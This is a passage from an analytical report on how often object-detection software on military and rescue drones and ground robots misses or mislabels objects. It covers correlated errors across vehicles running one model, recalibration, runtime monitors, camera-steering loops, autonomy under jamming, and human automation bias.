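Small size is the best-documented cause of misses. The detector in *LiG-DETR* scored 57.1 for large objects and 16.5 for small ones. Angelidis and colleagues analysed another collection, in which nine detectors kept a median of 34 per cent of their normal score on extremely small objects. When an object covers only a few pixels, a little haze can remove most of what distinguishes it. Hiding part of an object has a similar effect, since a truck under a branch may appear as two patches, neither shaped like a truck.

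Software can miss many people even in ordinary photographs. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran a widely used detector on a standard collection and accepted detections that scored at least 0.5. The detector found 64 per cent of the people. They call the misses silent failures because the detector gives no warning of them.

Weather and season change how both an object and its background look, as Maven's developers found when snow covered the tanks. The most common result seems to be that the software misses more objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study by Oksuz and colleagues in which a detector trained on one set of road pictures was tested on another, and most of its errors were missed objects.

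Sensors also deteriorate. Dust can scratch a lens, or vibration can put it slightly out of focus, so gradually that the picture doesn't look wrong on any single day. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) gives an idea of how much this could harm a model that predicts danger from camera images. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the model ranked them correctly 94 per cent of the time on familiar images, 77 per cent on blurred ones and 68 per cent on dark ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

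Common sense does not reliably predict which conditions will cause trouble. Angelidis and colleagues found that on one collection of drone video, detectors scored 25 per cent higher at night than by day, while trackers scored 30 per cent lower. But the detectors that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested on night photographs found almost nobody. A blanket statement in a manual that detectors work at night, or that they don't, would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

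### Swapped tracks and wrong positions

The software can fail even when every detection is correct. Suppose a white truck and a brown truck drive under a bridge and come out in the opposite order. The tracker predicts that the white one will be in front, so it attaches the white truck's identity to the brown one. Both bounding boxes still contain trucks and still score highly. But if the white truck had left an ammunition store and the brown one was on its way to market, the track history would now show the brown truck leaving the ammunition store.

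Ye and colleagues found many such switches even with the best tracker they ran. Angelidis and colleagues found that trackers that follow one object also do worse when they have to follow it for a long time, with the median of 41 trackers keeping only 34 per cent of its score.

A wrong ground position can be equally hard to notice. If a camera's angle sensor reads one degree low, it shifts every reported position in the same direction. Ten reports of the same truck may then agree but all be wrong. Averaging them reduces random errors but not this one.

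Some detectors estimate the uncertainty of each object's position, but these estimates can also be wrong. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested them for road vehicles by comparing how many objects should have been within a given distance of their predicted positions with how many were. For a laser scanner, the two shares differed by an average of 4.7 percentage points on familiar data and 6.4 on data with simulated faults and bad weather. A standard correction reduced the gap to 1.5 points on familiar data, but only to 5.3 on the data with faults and bad weather.

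### Wrong labels, decoys and misread meanings

A detector learns the errors in its training labels. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, had two general-purpose vision models draw boxes around vehicles in aerial pictures, then asked a person to accept or reject each box. The person accepted 65 per cent of the boxes in pictures of Miami and 48 per cent in pictures of industrial Los Angeles. Checking a box takes about a second, while drawing one takes 26 seconds. But because the person can only accept or reject boxes, any vehicle that both models missed stays unlabelled, and a detector trained on the pictures learns to treat it as background.

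Bad labels also make the test that should reveal them unreliable, because a detector isn't penalised for missing objects that the labellers missed. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a test picture that should have contained only unfamiliar objects but had a bottle, a familiar class, in one corner, so a correct answer was counted as an error.

An opponent can look for the conditions in which a detector fails and then create them with decoys and camouflage. A detector's average performance in natural conditions, including bad weather, is therefore a poor guide to its performance against deception. Simpson thought his own test showed how vulnerable such programs are to spoofing. Training data are also scarcest for an opponent's weapons, because few people can photograph a Russian or Chinese missile launcher from every side, as carmakers can with pedestrians.

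Armed forces do not publish how often decoys fool their detectors. In the trail test by Venkat and Anjali, the detector rarely picked out a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes, even though nobody was trying to deceive a sensor. This is a hint that camouflage may defeat such detectors.

A correct label can also mislead. A detector labels a farm truck "truck", the map uses a military symbol for trucks, and the officer reading the map sees a supply convoy. By every standard measure, this is a success. Better calibration doesn't help, because a score of 0.95 is the chance that the object is a truck, not the chance that it is military. If one truck in 50 on that road belongs to the army, an officer who reads every truck symbol as military will be wrong 98 per cent of the time, even with a perfect truck detector.

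Software can make the same kind of mistake when it acts on its own labels. *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) describes how an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018 as she crossed the road with a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her six seconds before the impact. The software labelled her an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and predicted different movement for each label. It did not determine that emergency braking was needed until 1.3 seconds before the impact, which was too late.

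### Forty vehicles with one model

If two people each miss 10 per cent of objects, and their misses are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of them. A third such person would cut that to 0.1 per cent. Forty vehicles that run the same model gain much less, because whatever makes an object hard for one copy to detect also makes it hard for the others.

Suppose the model misses 10 per cent of trucks overall, and 8 per cent of trucks carry a netting that it cannot recognise from any angle. The other misses depend on the view, so a second or third vehicle usually detects those trucks. But all forty vehicles will miss the 8 per cent that carry the netting.

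The timing of errors changes too. Suppose forty vehicles each watch a road with one truck on it. If each vehicle independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing its truck, about four miss on a typical day, and the chance that at least half do is less than one in a billion. If fog instead makes the model miss every truck on one day in ten, and it misses none on other days, the average is the same, but on the foggy days the commander sees forty empty roads.

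Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured how far errors coincide. They showed the same pictures to people and to neural networks, and compared how often two observers were both right or both wrong (*c*_obs) with how often chance alone would make them so (*c*_exp). Their measure is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If two observers each miss a share *m* of objects, it follows that both miss a share *m*² + κ*m*(1 − *m*). The table applies the measured values of κ to observers who each miss 10 per cent.

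| Pair | κ | Objects both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent observers | 0 | 1.0% |
| A person and a network | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Two people | 0.33 | 4.0% |
| Two networks of different design | 0.71 | 7.4% |
| Two copies of one network, same picture | 1 | 10% |

These values of κ come from pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People tend to classify such pictures by shape and networks by texture, which probably exaggerates the contrast. With newer models, Li and colleagues found values between people and models from 0 to 0.4, depending on the model. At 0.4, the pair would both miss the same 4.6 per cent.

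Buying from several suppliers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a study from the insurance industry, trained different kinds of model on the same pictures and found that errors were strongly correlated between similar designs but only weakly between quite different ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, which matters if vision-language models take over the interpretation of video. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on what it is compared with. Some shared misses reflect hard cases, such as a truck hidden behind a barn, and not shared training.

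### Finding weak spots before release

Supporters of the software reply that developers can find many of these failures in advance. Panev and colleagues, some of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory, used an image generator to make 5,453 aerial pictures of nine kinds of scene in varied seasons and weather, then tested nine detectors on the pictures. All nine did worse than their own average on city scenes, and seven did so on industrial scenes.

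The team added about 2,000 real pictures of each weak kind of scene to the training data, which originally held between 28,000 and 147,000 pictures. Eight of the nine detectors improved clearly, by up to 13 points. Adding the same number of randomly chosen pictures made two of the three designs worse in most scenes. However, the 13-point gain was measured on generated pictures, and the generator produced only conditions that somebody had thought to request, so it would not have produced a kind of netting that nobody had seen.

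The same approach can deal with a change of angle like the one in the Air Force test. *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging* (2025) inserted computer-generated objects into infrared pictures from drones. Training on objects shown from random camera angles worked about as well as training on objects matched to the true angle of each picture. An Air Force team that knew it would change sensors could have prepared for the new view this way, but it is harder to prepare for a change nobody has planned.

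### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration uses labelled results to correct the scores. If only 60 per cent of detections that scored 0.9 were right, the software changes later scores of 0.9 to 0.6. Beemelmanns and colleagues applied this to two detectors for road vehicles, using the original data to set the correction. They also tried a version that adjusts each detection's score according to how closely the detection resembles correct ones from training.

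| Calibration error, percentage points | Camera, familiar data | Camera, degraded data | Laser scanner, familiar data | Laser scanner, degraded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Standard recalibration | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Adjusted for resemblance to training | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Recalibration helps, even on degraded data, but the error on degraded data is still two to four times as large as on familiar data. The newer method adds little to the standard one.

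Labelled examples from the new setting would help more. In *VERDICT* (2026), which concerns software that reads documents, 100 labelled examples reduced the calibration error in all eight unfamiliar settings, but the error was still between 7 and 35 points, compared with 3 to 5 in the familiar setting. A drone unit that has just moved to a new region may have no labelled examples, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes recalibration without them as difficult.

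Recalibration also can't recover a truck that the detector missed, because it only corrects the scores of objects the detector found. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a study in which recalibration improved the scores in fog while the detector's boxes remained less accurate. A commander can use well-calibrated scores to judge how far to trust a reported truck, but not to judge whether a road with no detections is empty.

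### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another safeguard is a second program that monitors the first. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) groups these monitors by what they check. Some check whether the vehicle is operating in the conditions its designers planned for, such as daylight and a certain range of heights. Others compare the picture with the training data, and a third group is meant to predict whether the detector will fail on that picture.

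A list of permitted conditions is easy to understand and would have caught the change of angle in the Air Force test, but it doesn't catch failures within the permitted range. Comparing pictures with the training data seems more general, but Dario and colleagues cite work showing that unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, so a detector may work well on an unfamiliar road and then miss a man on a familiar one.

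Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well monitors could foresee the failures of software that detects people in pictures. Each monitor rejected pictures that looked risky, and the researchers counted how many of the people in the remaining pictures the detector found. It found 64.3 per cent without a monitor, and between 65.1 and 65.5 per cent with three standard monitors for unfamiliar input. With the researchers' own monitor, which was trained on examples of the detector's failures, it found 84.5 per cent. In rain, snow and fog, that monitor's advantage over the standard ones shrank to about three or four points (71.4 per cent against 67.3 to 68.3).

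Even at the best of these figures, the detector misses about one person in six in pictures the monitor has approved. The monitor also raised a false warning on about 5 per cent of the pictures in which the detector found everyone. On video at 30 frames a second, that could mean more than one false warning every second unless the software combined them.

A detector's own confidence cannot replace a separate monitor. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, methods that used only the model's predictions were barely better than chance at identifying dark, blurred or otherwise altered images. Separate measures of abnormality did much better. *SAM3-O2D2* reports a newer monitor for individual objects in everyday photographs, which passed 6.6 per cent of unfamiliar objects as familiar and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of familiar ones. This monitor checks only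 objects that a detector has already boxed, so it can catch a dumpster labelled as a car but not a truck that the detector missed.

A warning that the software may fail is useful only if the vehicle or its operator acts on it. Abraham and colleagues proposed that search-and-rescue drones compare the current weather with the weather in their training pictures, and request a person's input before acting when the match is poor. In their example, a drone finds a possible victim in snow with a score of 0.43 and sends video to the operator. They left building the full system to later work.

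### Disagreement between models, and monitoring after release

Running a second model and looking for disagreements exposes few errors if both models tend to miss the same objects. In the table of shared misses, at a κ of 0.71, the second network also misses 74 per cent of the trucks that the first misses, so disagreement exposes only about a quarter of the misses. A person who searched the same pictures would expose 84 per cent, but this would require all the labour that the software was meant to save. Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried combining six copies of a detector that differed only in their random starting points. The combination was no better calibrated than a single detector, and less accurate, partly because merging the six sets of boxes confused objects that stood close together.

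A more basic problem with monitoring after release is that when a detector reports fewer trucks than it did last month, its output looks the same whether some trucks have gone or it is missing more of them. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states the general result that, without further assumptions, unlabelled data and a detector's outputs do not determine how well it is performing. One common method uses average confidence as an estimate of accuracy. In the Air Force test, that estimate would have been 90 per cent.

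The only dependable remedy is to find out what was really there. A unit can do this by having someone examine a random sample of the recorded video, including stretches where the software found nothing, or by driving vehicles with GPS trackers through the area. Checking only the alerts would count false alarms but not misses. Reviewing a random sample takes time, though, and a convoy may be on the road before the review is finished.

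### Human errors are correlated too

Defenders of the software can fairly object that this sets a standard people don't meet. The figure of 1 per cent for two human watchers assumes they err independently, but in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people made the same errors much more often than chance would predict. Errors probably coincide even more often in real crews, who share a briefing and talk while they watch. In Kabul, for example, several people watched the same car with the same expectation.

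Human errors are also harder to measure and correct than software errors. An engineer can run a detector on the same 10,000 pictures before and after a change and compare the number of errors, but a crew would get tired and remember the pictures. When Maven's developers retrained their software for snow, every copy could receive the improvement, though a faulty update would spread just as fast. Each new operator has to be taught the lessons of Uruzgan separately.

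The objection is right that human watchers don't fail independently, but the problem of the forty vehicles remains. A bad briefing misleads only the crews who heard it, whereas a blind spot in a shared model affects every vehicle that runs it, on every shift, until somebody outside the system notices. The measurements also favour pairing a person with a network over pairing two people or two networks, because the mixed pair has the least overlap in what its members miss. That benefit depends on the person searching the whole picture, not just the parts the software has marked.

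## What changes when detections steer the vehicle?

Once software points the camera, even a person who watches the entire feed sees only the places where the software has pointed it. Each detection changes the next picture, which limits what the software can detect after that. This loop can correct the software's mistakes or hide them.

### How the loop works

Suppose a drone watches a road at night with one camera. The camera starts on a wide view, and the detector gives a warm spot beside the road a score of 0.35. The software turns the camera towards the spot and zooms in. The spot covers many more pixels in the next frames, and the detector scores it again. If the score rises to 0.9, the software starts tracking the spot and keeps the camera on it, perhaps changing the drone's route to do so. If the score falls, the camera returns to the wide view.

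The second look can remove most false alarms. In the earlier rocket-launcher example, only 18 of the detector's 218 alerts were right. Suppose the software zooms in on all 218 vehicles, confirms 95 per cent of the launchers and rejects 90 per cent of the others. About 17 true alerts and 20 false ones remain, so nearly half are right.

While a camera is zoomed in on a detection, it covers little else. By the Johnson criteria, recognising an object takes about four times as much detail as detecting it, so the close view covers about a sixteenth of the ground. If the detector raises two alerts a minute and each close look takes 15 seconds, the camera spends half its time zoomed in. A man who crosses a gap between two walls in a few seconds then has an even chance of crossing while the camera is pointing elsewhere. If an uninterrupted wide view would catch 60 per cent of such men, the interrupted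 view would catch about 30 per cent. False alarms therefore cause misses, and an opponent with a few convincing decoys can keep the camera zoomed in on them. A second camera that stays on the wide view avoids the problem but adds weight and uses power.

### What the wide view misses

Suppose an area contains 1,000 trucks. The wide view catches 60 per cent of them, and the close view correctly identifies 95 per cent of those. The share that the whole system finds is

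*P*(found) = *P*(wide view catches it) × *P*(close view identifies it | wide view caught it) = 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57.

The system finds 570 trucks. It rejects another 30 after a close look, and the camera never turns towards the other 400.

A developer who tests the software on the close-up recordings will find that it identified 570 of the 600 trucks in them, and can honestly report a score of 95 per cent. The test omits the other 400 trucks because no close-ups of them exist. Counting those as misses too, the software missed 430 of 1,000 trucks, so its true miss rate is 43 per cent rather than the 5 per cent measured in the test.

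Even the 95 per cent may not hold for the other 400 trucks. The wide view probably catches the easier ones, which stand in the open or have warm engines. If a better wide view also caught the harder ones, the close view's score might fall even though its software had not changed.

A developer who relies on the 95 per cent figure may also work on the wrong part of the system. Perfecting the close view would raise the total only from 57 to 60 per cent, while increasing the wide view's share from 60 to 70 per cent would raise the total to 66.5 per cent.

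Retraining doesn't necessarily close the gap. In DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps to receive new smart sensor system for MQ-9 Reaper drones* (2025), Lieutenant Colonel Eric Duchene said the US Marine Corps hopes to collect data from its own aircraft, retrain its models quickly and eventually let operators adjust them during a flight. If most of that data is close-ups of things the old model flagged, the new model will be trained on few examples of what the old one missed.

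One way to measure the misses is to have the camera look closely at some of the places where the software detected nothing. This is slow when trucks are rare. If the 400 missed trucks are scattered among 100,000 patches of apparently empty ground, the camera has to examine about 250 patches to find one truck and 2,500 to find ten. At 15 seconds per patch, finding ten takes more than ten hours. Driving trucks with GPS trackers through the area is usually quicker. Reviewing the wide-view recordings is of limited help, because the reviewer may not recognise a truck four pixels wide either.

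### From an alert to an attack

The harm from an error depends on what the software can do with a detection. The table lists the main uses, roughly in order of consequence.

| Use of a detection | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the operator | Takes a few seconds of attention | The operator may still see the object |
| Point the camera | The camera stops watching everything else | Nobody gets a close view |
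| Follow an object or change route | Uses up battery and leaves ground unsearched | The vehicle goes past |
| Avoid a collision | The vehicle brakes or swerves for nothing | The vehicle crashes |
| Direct other vehicles | Several vehicles leave their own areas | No vehicle goes to look |
| Propose or engage a target | People who are not targets may die | An attacker may escape |

False alarms waste much more time when the vehicle changes its route to inspect them. The search software that Gotovac and colleagues tested found 28 people and raised 370 false alarms in 203 photographs. A person at a screen could confirm or dismiss all 398 detections in about 20 minutes, at three seconds each. A drone that spent 15 seconds inspecting each one would need an hour and 40 minutes, or more than three flights on a half-hour battery.

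A vehicle that follows a false detection also stops searching. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a staged scenario in which a rescue drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. A ball moves and stays in view, so tracking alone would not have corrected the mistake.

There is often no time to check a detection again before a collision, so designers have to decide in advance whether they would rather risk needless stops or missed ones. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, according to Abraham and colleagues, the company had not enabled emergency braking in those circumstances because it wanted to reduce erratic behaviour. The car therefore did not stop automatically when it needed to, and Uber had not designed the system to alert the human driver.

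Aircraft can avoid much of this difficulty because they only need to detect that something is in the way. The collision-avoidance equipment for the Marines' Reapers consists mainly of a radar and transponders, which exchange signals with other aircraft, according to HigherGov's *Marine Group 5 UAS Series*, a summary of a Navy budget request. Neither needs to recognise an aircraft in an image, although an aircraft without a transponder will not reply to the signals.

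When one vehicle's detection directs others, a single false alarm can divert the whole group from its work. A second vehicle with the same model provides only weak confirmation, since it tends to make the same mistakes. This use is still largely at the demonstration stage. Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), a press release, concerns a demonstration on 10 September with an MQ-20 Avenger drone as the test aircraft.

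The public record on weapons covers policy more than performance. The defence news site TWZ reported in 2020 that the US Air Force insisted a person would always be in the loop, however autonomous its drones became. But software that steers the camera influences that person's decision by affecting what they see. An officer who approves a strike from a close-up of a car may never see the children in the next courtyard, because the software has not pointed the camera there.

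### Software that points aircraft sensors

The American projects to automate the Reaper's sensors began with modest aims. The company SRC developed Agile Condor, a computer in a pod, for the Air Force's research laboratory and delivered the first one in 2016. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, announced in September 2020 that it had flown the pod on that aircraft. According to TWZ, the onboard software detects and classifies objects, highlights the interesting ones for people elsewhere, and discards imagery that looks empty. SRC argued that a drone collects more data than its radio link can carry or analysts can review.

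That is a good reason not to transmit everything. But the software also labels a frame as empty when it fails to detect a truck, so deleting such frames destroys the evidence of its misses. A full day of ordinary video at 5 megabits a second takes up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card, and analysts could check a sample after landing. Keeping all the output is harder for sensors that film whole cities, because they produce far more.

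The Pentagon's AI centre wanted its Smart Sensor project to go beyond recognising objects. General Atomics announced in *GA-ASI Awarded Smart Sensor Contract* (2020) that it would receive $93.3 million to demonstrate onboard AI that recognises objects, controls a Reaper's sensors and directs its flight. The core software, called the Brain, came from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. According to CDAO (2022), the Pentagon office that took over the project, the Brain can control several sensors, draw inferences from their data and report without analysts on the ground. Janes reports that the project's video-processing software also went into the Agile Condor pod.

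Using several sensors could improve the weak first stage of the loop. The Reaper in the 2020 contract was to carry a synthetic aperture radar and a receiver for electronic signals. Suppose a radar in the truck example also catches 60 per cent of the trucks, and its misses are unrelated to the camera's. Together the two sensors would catch 84 per cent, and the system would find about 80 per cent instead of 57. The gain would be smaller in practice, because the same barn roof can hide a truck from both.

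The evidence that Smart Sensor works comes from its sponsors and its maker. In April and May 2022, Air Force test pilots flew it for four weeks over a range in the western United States. This was a developmental test, in which specialists check that a system works as designed. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who had led the AI centre, said that the team met most of its technical objectives. He acknowledged that the flights had not reached operational testing, in which ordinary crews use a system under realistic conditions. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024) reports that the company also successfully demonstrated the system at sea during a 90-day deployment in the Indo-Pacific in 2023. The Pentagon then funded further development under a $94.8 million contract due to run until March 2026. None of these announcements gives a hit rate or a number of false alarms.

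Colonel Nicole Ruff-Lehman, who headed the Air Force's MQ-9 office, said in CDAO's account that the service was "not looking to replace human operators". She wanted them to supervise the aircraft and take manual control when a complex problem arose. Reporting without ground analysts would still replace much of their work. The supervisor would also have to notice the complex problem, and would get no sign of one if the wide view missed a truck.

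The Marine Corps pursued autonomy for its drones' sensors first and left the flying to people. Lieutenant Colonel Leigh Irwin, the drone programme's director, said in 2024 that autonomy for the aircraft was "too far away" (DefenseScoop, *Marines pursuing AI for sensor autonomy on multi-mission tactical drones*). She wanted software that would direct the sensors and alert a sensor operator to anything important, so that nobody had to stare at one screen all the time. She didn't expect the software to be ready in 2026.

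A year later, Duchene gave a much earlier date, saying that a smart sensor system would arrive in the last quarter of 2025 with a new pod called SkyTower II. The system would automate what operators now do by hand, which is to find an object and take closer and closer views until they can identify it. This is the same sequence as in the truck example, so the number to ask for is how many objects the system detects in the first view.

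Public sources do not show that Marines now use the system on operations. NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command, said that a Marine squadron would deploy with SkyTower II in 2026, but that does not show that the smart sensor went too. HigherGov lists the smart sensor as part of a kit that includes a workstation for processing and exploiting the data, so the Marines evidently still expect people to do some of the analysis.

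Overwatch Imaging, an Oregon company, sells a simpler product called Automated Sensor Operator. Its founder, Greg Davis, told Burgess (2026), in *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*, that a small, rugged computer goes between the crew's workstation and the sensor and sends the sensor the same kind of commands the crew would. It searches and alerts the crew when it finds something. The aircraft's mission computer needs no changes, so the product is easier to install than a new sensor.

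Davis says the Navy sometimes doesn't collect data because it knows nobody will have time to look at it. In that case, even a wide view that catches 60 per cent of objects is a gain. He also says the software gives crews "super-human vision", but he offers no test results to support this. The product is compatible with sensors on the Navy's Seahawk helicopters and Poseidon patrol aircraft, though that doesn't mean it is in service on them. Overwatch has worked for two years under a Navy small-business contract for AI video processing.

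### Ground robots in Ukraine

In Ukraine, detections have steered vehicles on combat missions. A regiment of the National Guard's Khartiia corps sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv sector, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). Another system had already travelled the route and scanned it with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. The robot's software used its cameras to recognise the road, its edges and any obstacles, and steered the vehicle. An operator could change the route and set the speed for each section.

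On one trip, the software drove 93 per cent of the way and the operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres, according to the unit, which helped to develop the system. The robot may still have depended on the operator to finish the trip. If those 1.4 kilometres included a ditch that the software could not cross, then without a radio link the robot would have stopped there, and the supplies would not have reached the soldiers waiting for them. The unit wants one operator to supervise several robots, which works only if they don't need help at the same time.

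Another Ukrainian unit, the Achilles brigade, tried the AI KIT system on TerMIT ground robots in late August 2026. The maker, Tencore, called this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Tencore said the route took 17 hours but did not say how much of the driving the software did.

AI KIT simplifies the recognition problem. Off the road, the software only has to look for a passable route or tracks left by other vehicles. When a fallen tree or a wrecked vehicle is in the way, the software estimates the obstacle's size and nature without needing to identify it. A preset rule then determines whether the robot goes on, and what it does if it can't. Mistaking the wreck for a tree would count as an error on a detector's test but wouldn't change what the robot does.

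### Less autonomy when the software is less reliable

Abraham and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame have worked out in some detail how a vehicle could limit its own actions when its detector is unreliable. Their DroneResponse system sends several small drones to search for people, for example in a river. A drone normally switches from searching to tracking when its detector finds a person with enough confidence. They propose making permission to switch depend on an estimate of the detector's current reliability.

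The software estimates the detector's reliability with two checks. First, it runs the detector several times on the same picture, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and also allows for known camera noise. If the answers vary widely, the detector is uncertain. The software ignores brief changes in uncertainty so that a moment of glare doesn't keep changing the result. Second, it compares present conditions, such as the weather, viewing angle and terrain, with those in the training pictures. If either check fails, the drone treats its detector as unreliable.

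The drone then acts on both the detector's score and the estimate. In the researchers' example, tracking requires a score of 0.4. They set a lower threshold for alerts but do not specify it.

| Detector's score | Detector seems reliable | Detector seems unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | Track the person and tell the operator | Send an urgent alert and request permission to track |
| Between the alert threshold and 0.4 | Send a low-priority alert and carry on | Send a low-priority alert and carry on |
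| Below the alert threshold | Carry on searching | Carry on searching |

In clear weather, the drone would start tracking a possible victim with a score of 0.43. In snow that the training pictures did not cover, the same score would instead make the drone send the operator a request to confirm the sighting. The operator could then agree, reject the sighting, or tell the drone to move and send more pictures.

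The bottom row of the table is the weak point. Snow may lower the score of a real victim from 0.43 to 0.1, and the drone then flies on without requesting human review, even if the system has correctly flagged its detector as unreliable. A rule that starts with a detection cannot respond to a miss. A better response to snow is to change the search. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang describe drones that fly lower and slower when they detect rain, to keep the pictures clear. However, halving both height and speed cuts the area that a drone searches each minute to a quarter.

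Requests can also arrive faster than the operator can answer them. Snow affects every drone in the area, so their detectors are likely to become unreliable at the same time. If ten drones each make a request every five minutes, and each request takes the operator 45 seconds, a minute's requests take 90 seconds to answer. After ten minutes, about seven requests are waiting. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the operator answer the most important ones first while the other drones use their "best judgments". That gives the drones more freedom when their detectors are least reliable. Landing four of the ten would be safer, since one operator could just keep up with the remaining six.

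The proposal is still mostly a design. The researchers had built parts of it, including a program that recognises weather, but had not tested the thresholds. Its safety also depends on how good the reliability estimate is.

### When nobody can be asked

A drone cannot get permission from a person when its data link is down. Abraham and colleagues mainly consider tasks in which a person has time to respond, so the drone needs another rule for this case. Drone autopilots already have such a rule. In DroneResponse, a drone that loses its signal or runs low on battery returns to its launch point, though operators can set it to land at the nearest prepared site instead.

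A rescue drone can fly home with its pictures so that a person can judge a doubtful sighting, but this is slow. A drone 3 kilometres out that flies at 10 metres a second takes five minutes to get back. On the way, it loses sight of the possible victim, who could drift 300 metres in those five minutes in a river that flows at a metre a second.

The right fallback depends on the vehicle. Unlike a fixed-wing aircraft, a ground robot can stop and wait, but it may soon be destroyed if it stops on a road the enemy is watching. Tencore is still working on letting its robots continue without an operator, communications or GPS, and says most of the missions customers have asked for require this.

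Armed forces also object to sending vehicles home because, if every drone returns when it loses its link, an enemy can end every mission by switching on a jammer. This is the best argument for letting software decide on board, and sponsors of the American projects often make it. Ruff-Lehman gave jamming as a reason for the high demand for autonomy, and the Air Force has suggested that Agile Condor could help drones navigate and avoid threats when both the control link and GPS are blocked. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, published by the Ukrainian news agency УНН in September 2026, reports that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

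The argument is sound for movement. A vehicle without a link still has to steer, avoid obstacles and respond when its road is blocked, and nobody else can make those decisions for it. But the lack of a link does not mean that the vehicle must also identify objects or act on the identification. The Ukrainian ground robots have to detect whether they can get past a wreck, but they can carry supplies without identifying which side the wreck belongs to.

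Planners can often arrange a mission so that the vehicle has to make fewer decisions while out of contact. The Khartiia unit scanned its route beforehand, so the robot had less to work out on the way. A mine-hunting vehicle can mark a suspicious object and leave identification until the vehicle surfaces. The Marine Corps plans to use its Reapers partly as relays that keep other units connected. Each of these measures has drawbacks. For example, a route scan takes time and may be out of date after one night of shelling, and a relay aircraft is itself a target.

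A poor link is also much more useful than no link. At 10 kilobits a second, which is far too slow for video, it can send a 20-kilobyte picture of a suspected truck in 16 seconds. The operator can then check whether it is a truck, which is useful if it will still be there in half a minute.

The hardest case is a target that moves within minutes while jamming blocks all communication with the vehicle. People cannot identify the target in advance, and it will escape if the vehicle waits, so a commander has to choose beforehand whether to let the vehicle act on its own identification or let the target go. Time pressure makes the first option more tempting but does not make the identification more accurate.

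## Does a person who checks the output catch the errors?

When the link to a vehicle works, armed forces usually have a person check the software's output before any serious action. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people do this, mostly with pilots, because cockpit alarms raised the same problem long before drones did. In their experiments, people who have time and can see the raw data catch most of the errors, but busy people often do worse with an unreliable aid than with none.

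### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. It can cause errors of commission, such as firing on a tractor because the software labelled it a tank, and errors of omission, such as sending a convoy down a road without looking at the video because the software raised no alert.

People can also reject software that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion, so letting a person overrule the software does not by itself prevent errors. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

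Distrusting the software is a mistake only if it is reliable enough to trust on that kind of case, and the person on watch seldom has the figures to know whether it is. Most people go by experience, and false alarms affect them differently than misses do.

### What false alarms and misses do to the checker

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. Compliance is how readily they respond when it sounds, and reliance is how far they assume that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, whereas misses mainly reduce reliance and send people back to watching the raw data themselves.

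Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tested this with 39 student pilots. Each flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, inspected them with its camera and looked for small camouflaged objects on the way. The pilots also had to notice when one of the drone's own systems failed, which happened ten times. One group had no alarm for these failures. The others had an audible alarm that was either perfect or right about 60 per cent of the time. The imperfect alarms' errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The pilots knew which kind of alarm they had. The researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements.

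| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures noticed while busy with the camera | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average time to respond while busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time before first look at the gauges while busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of viewing time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

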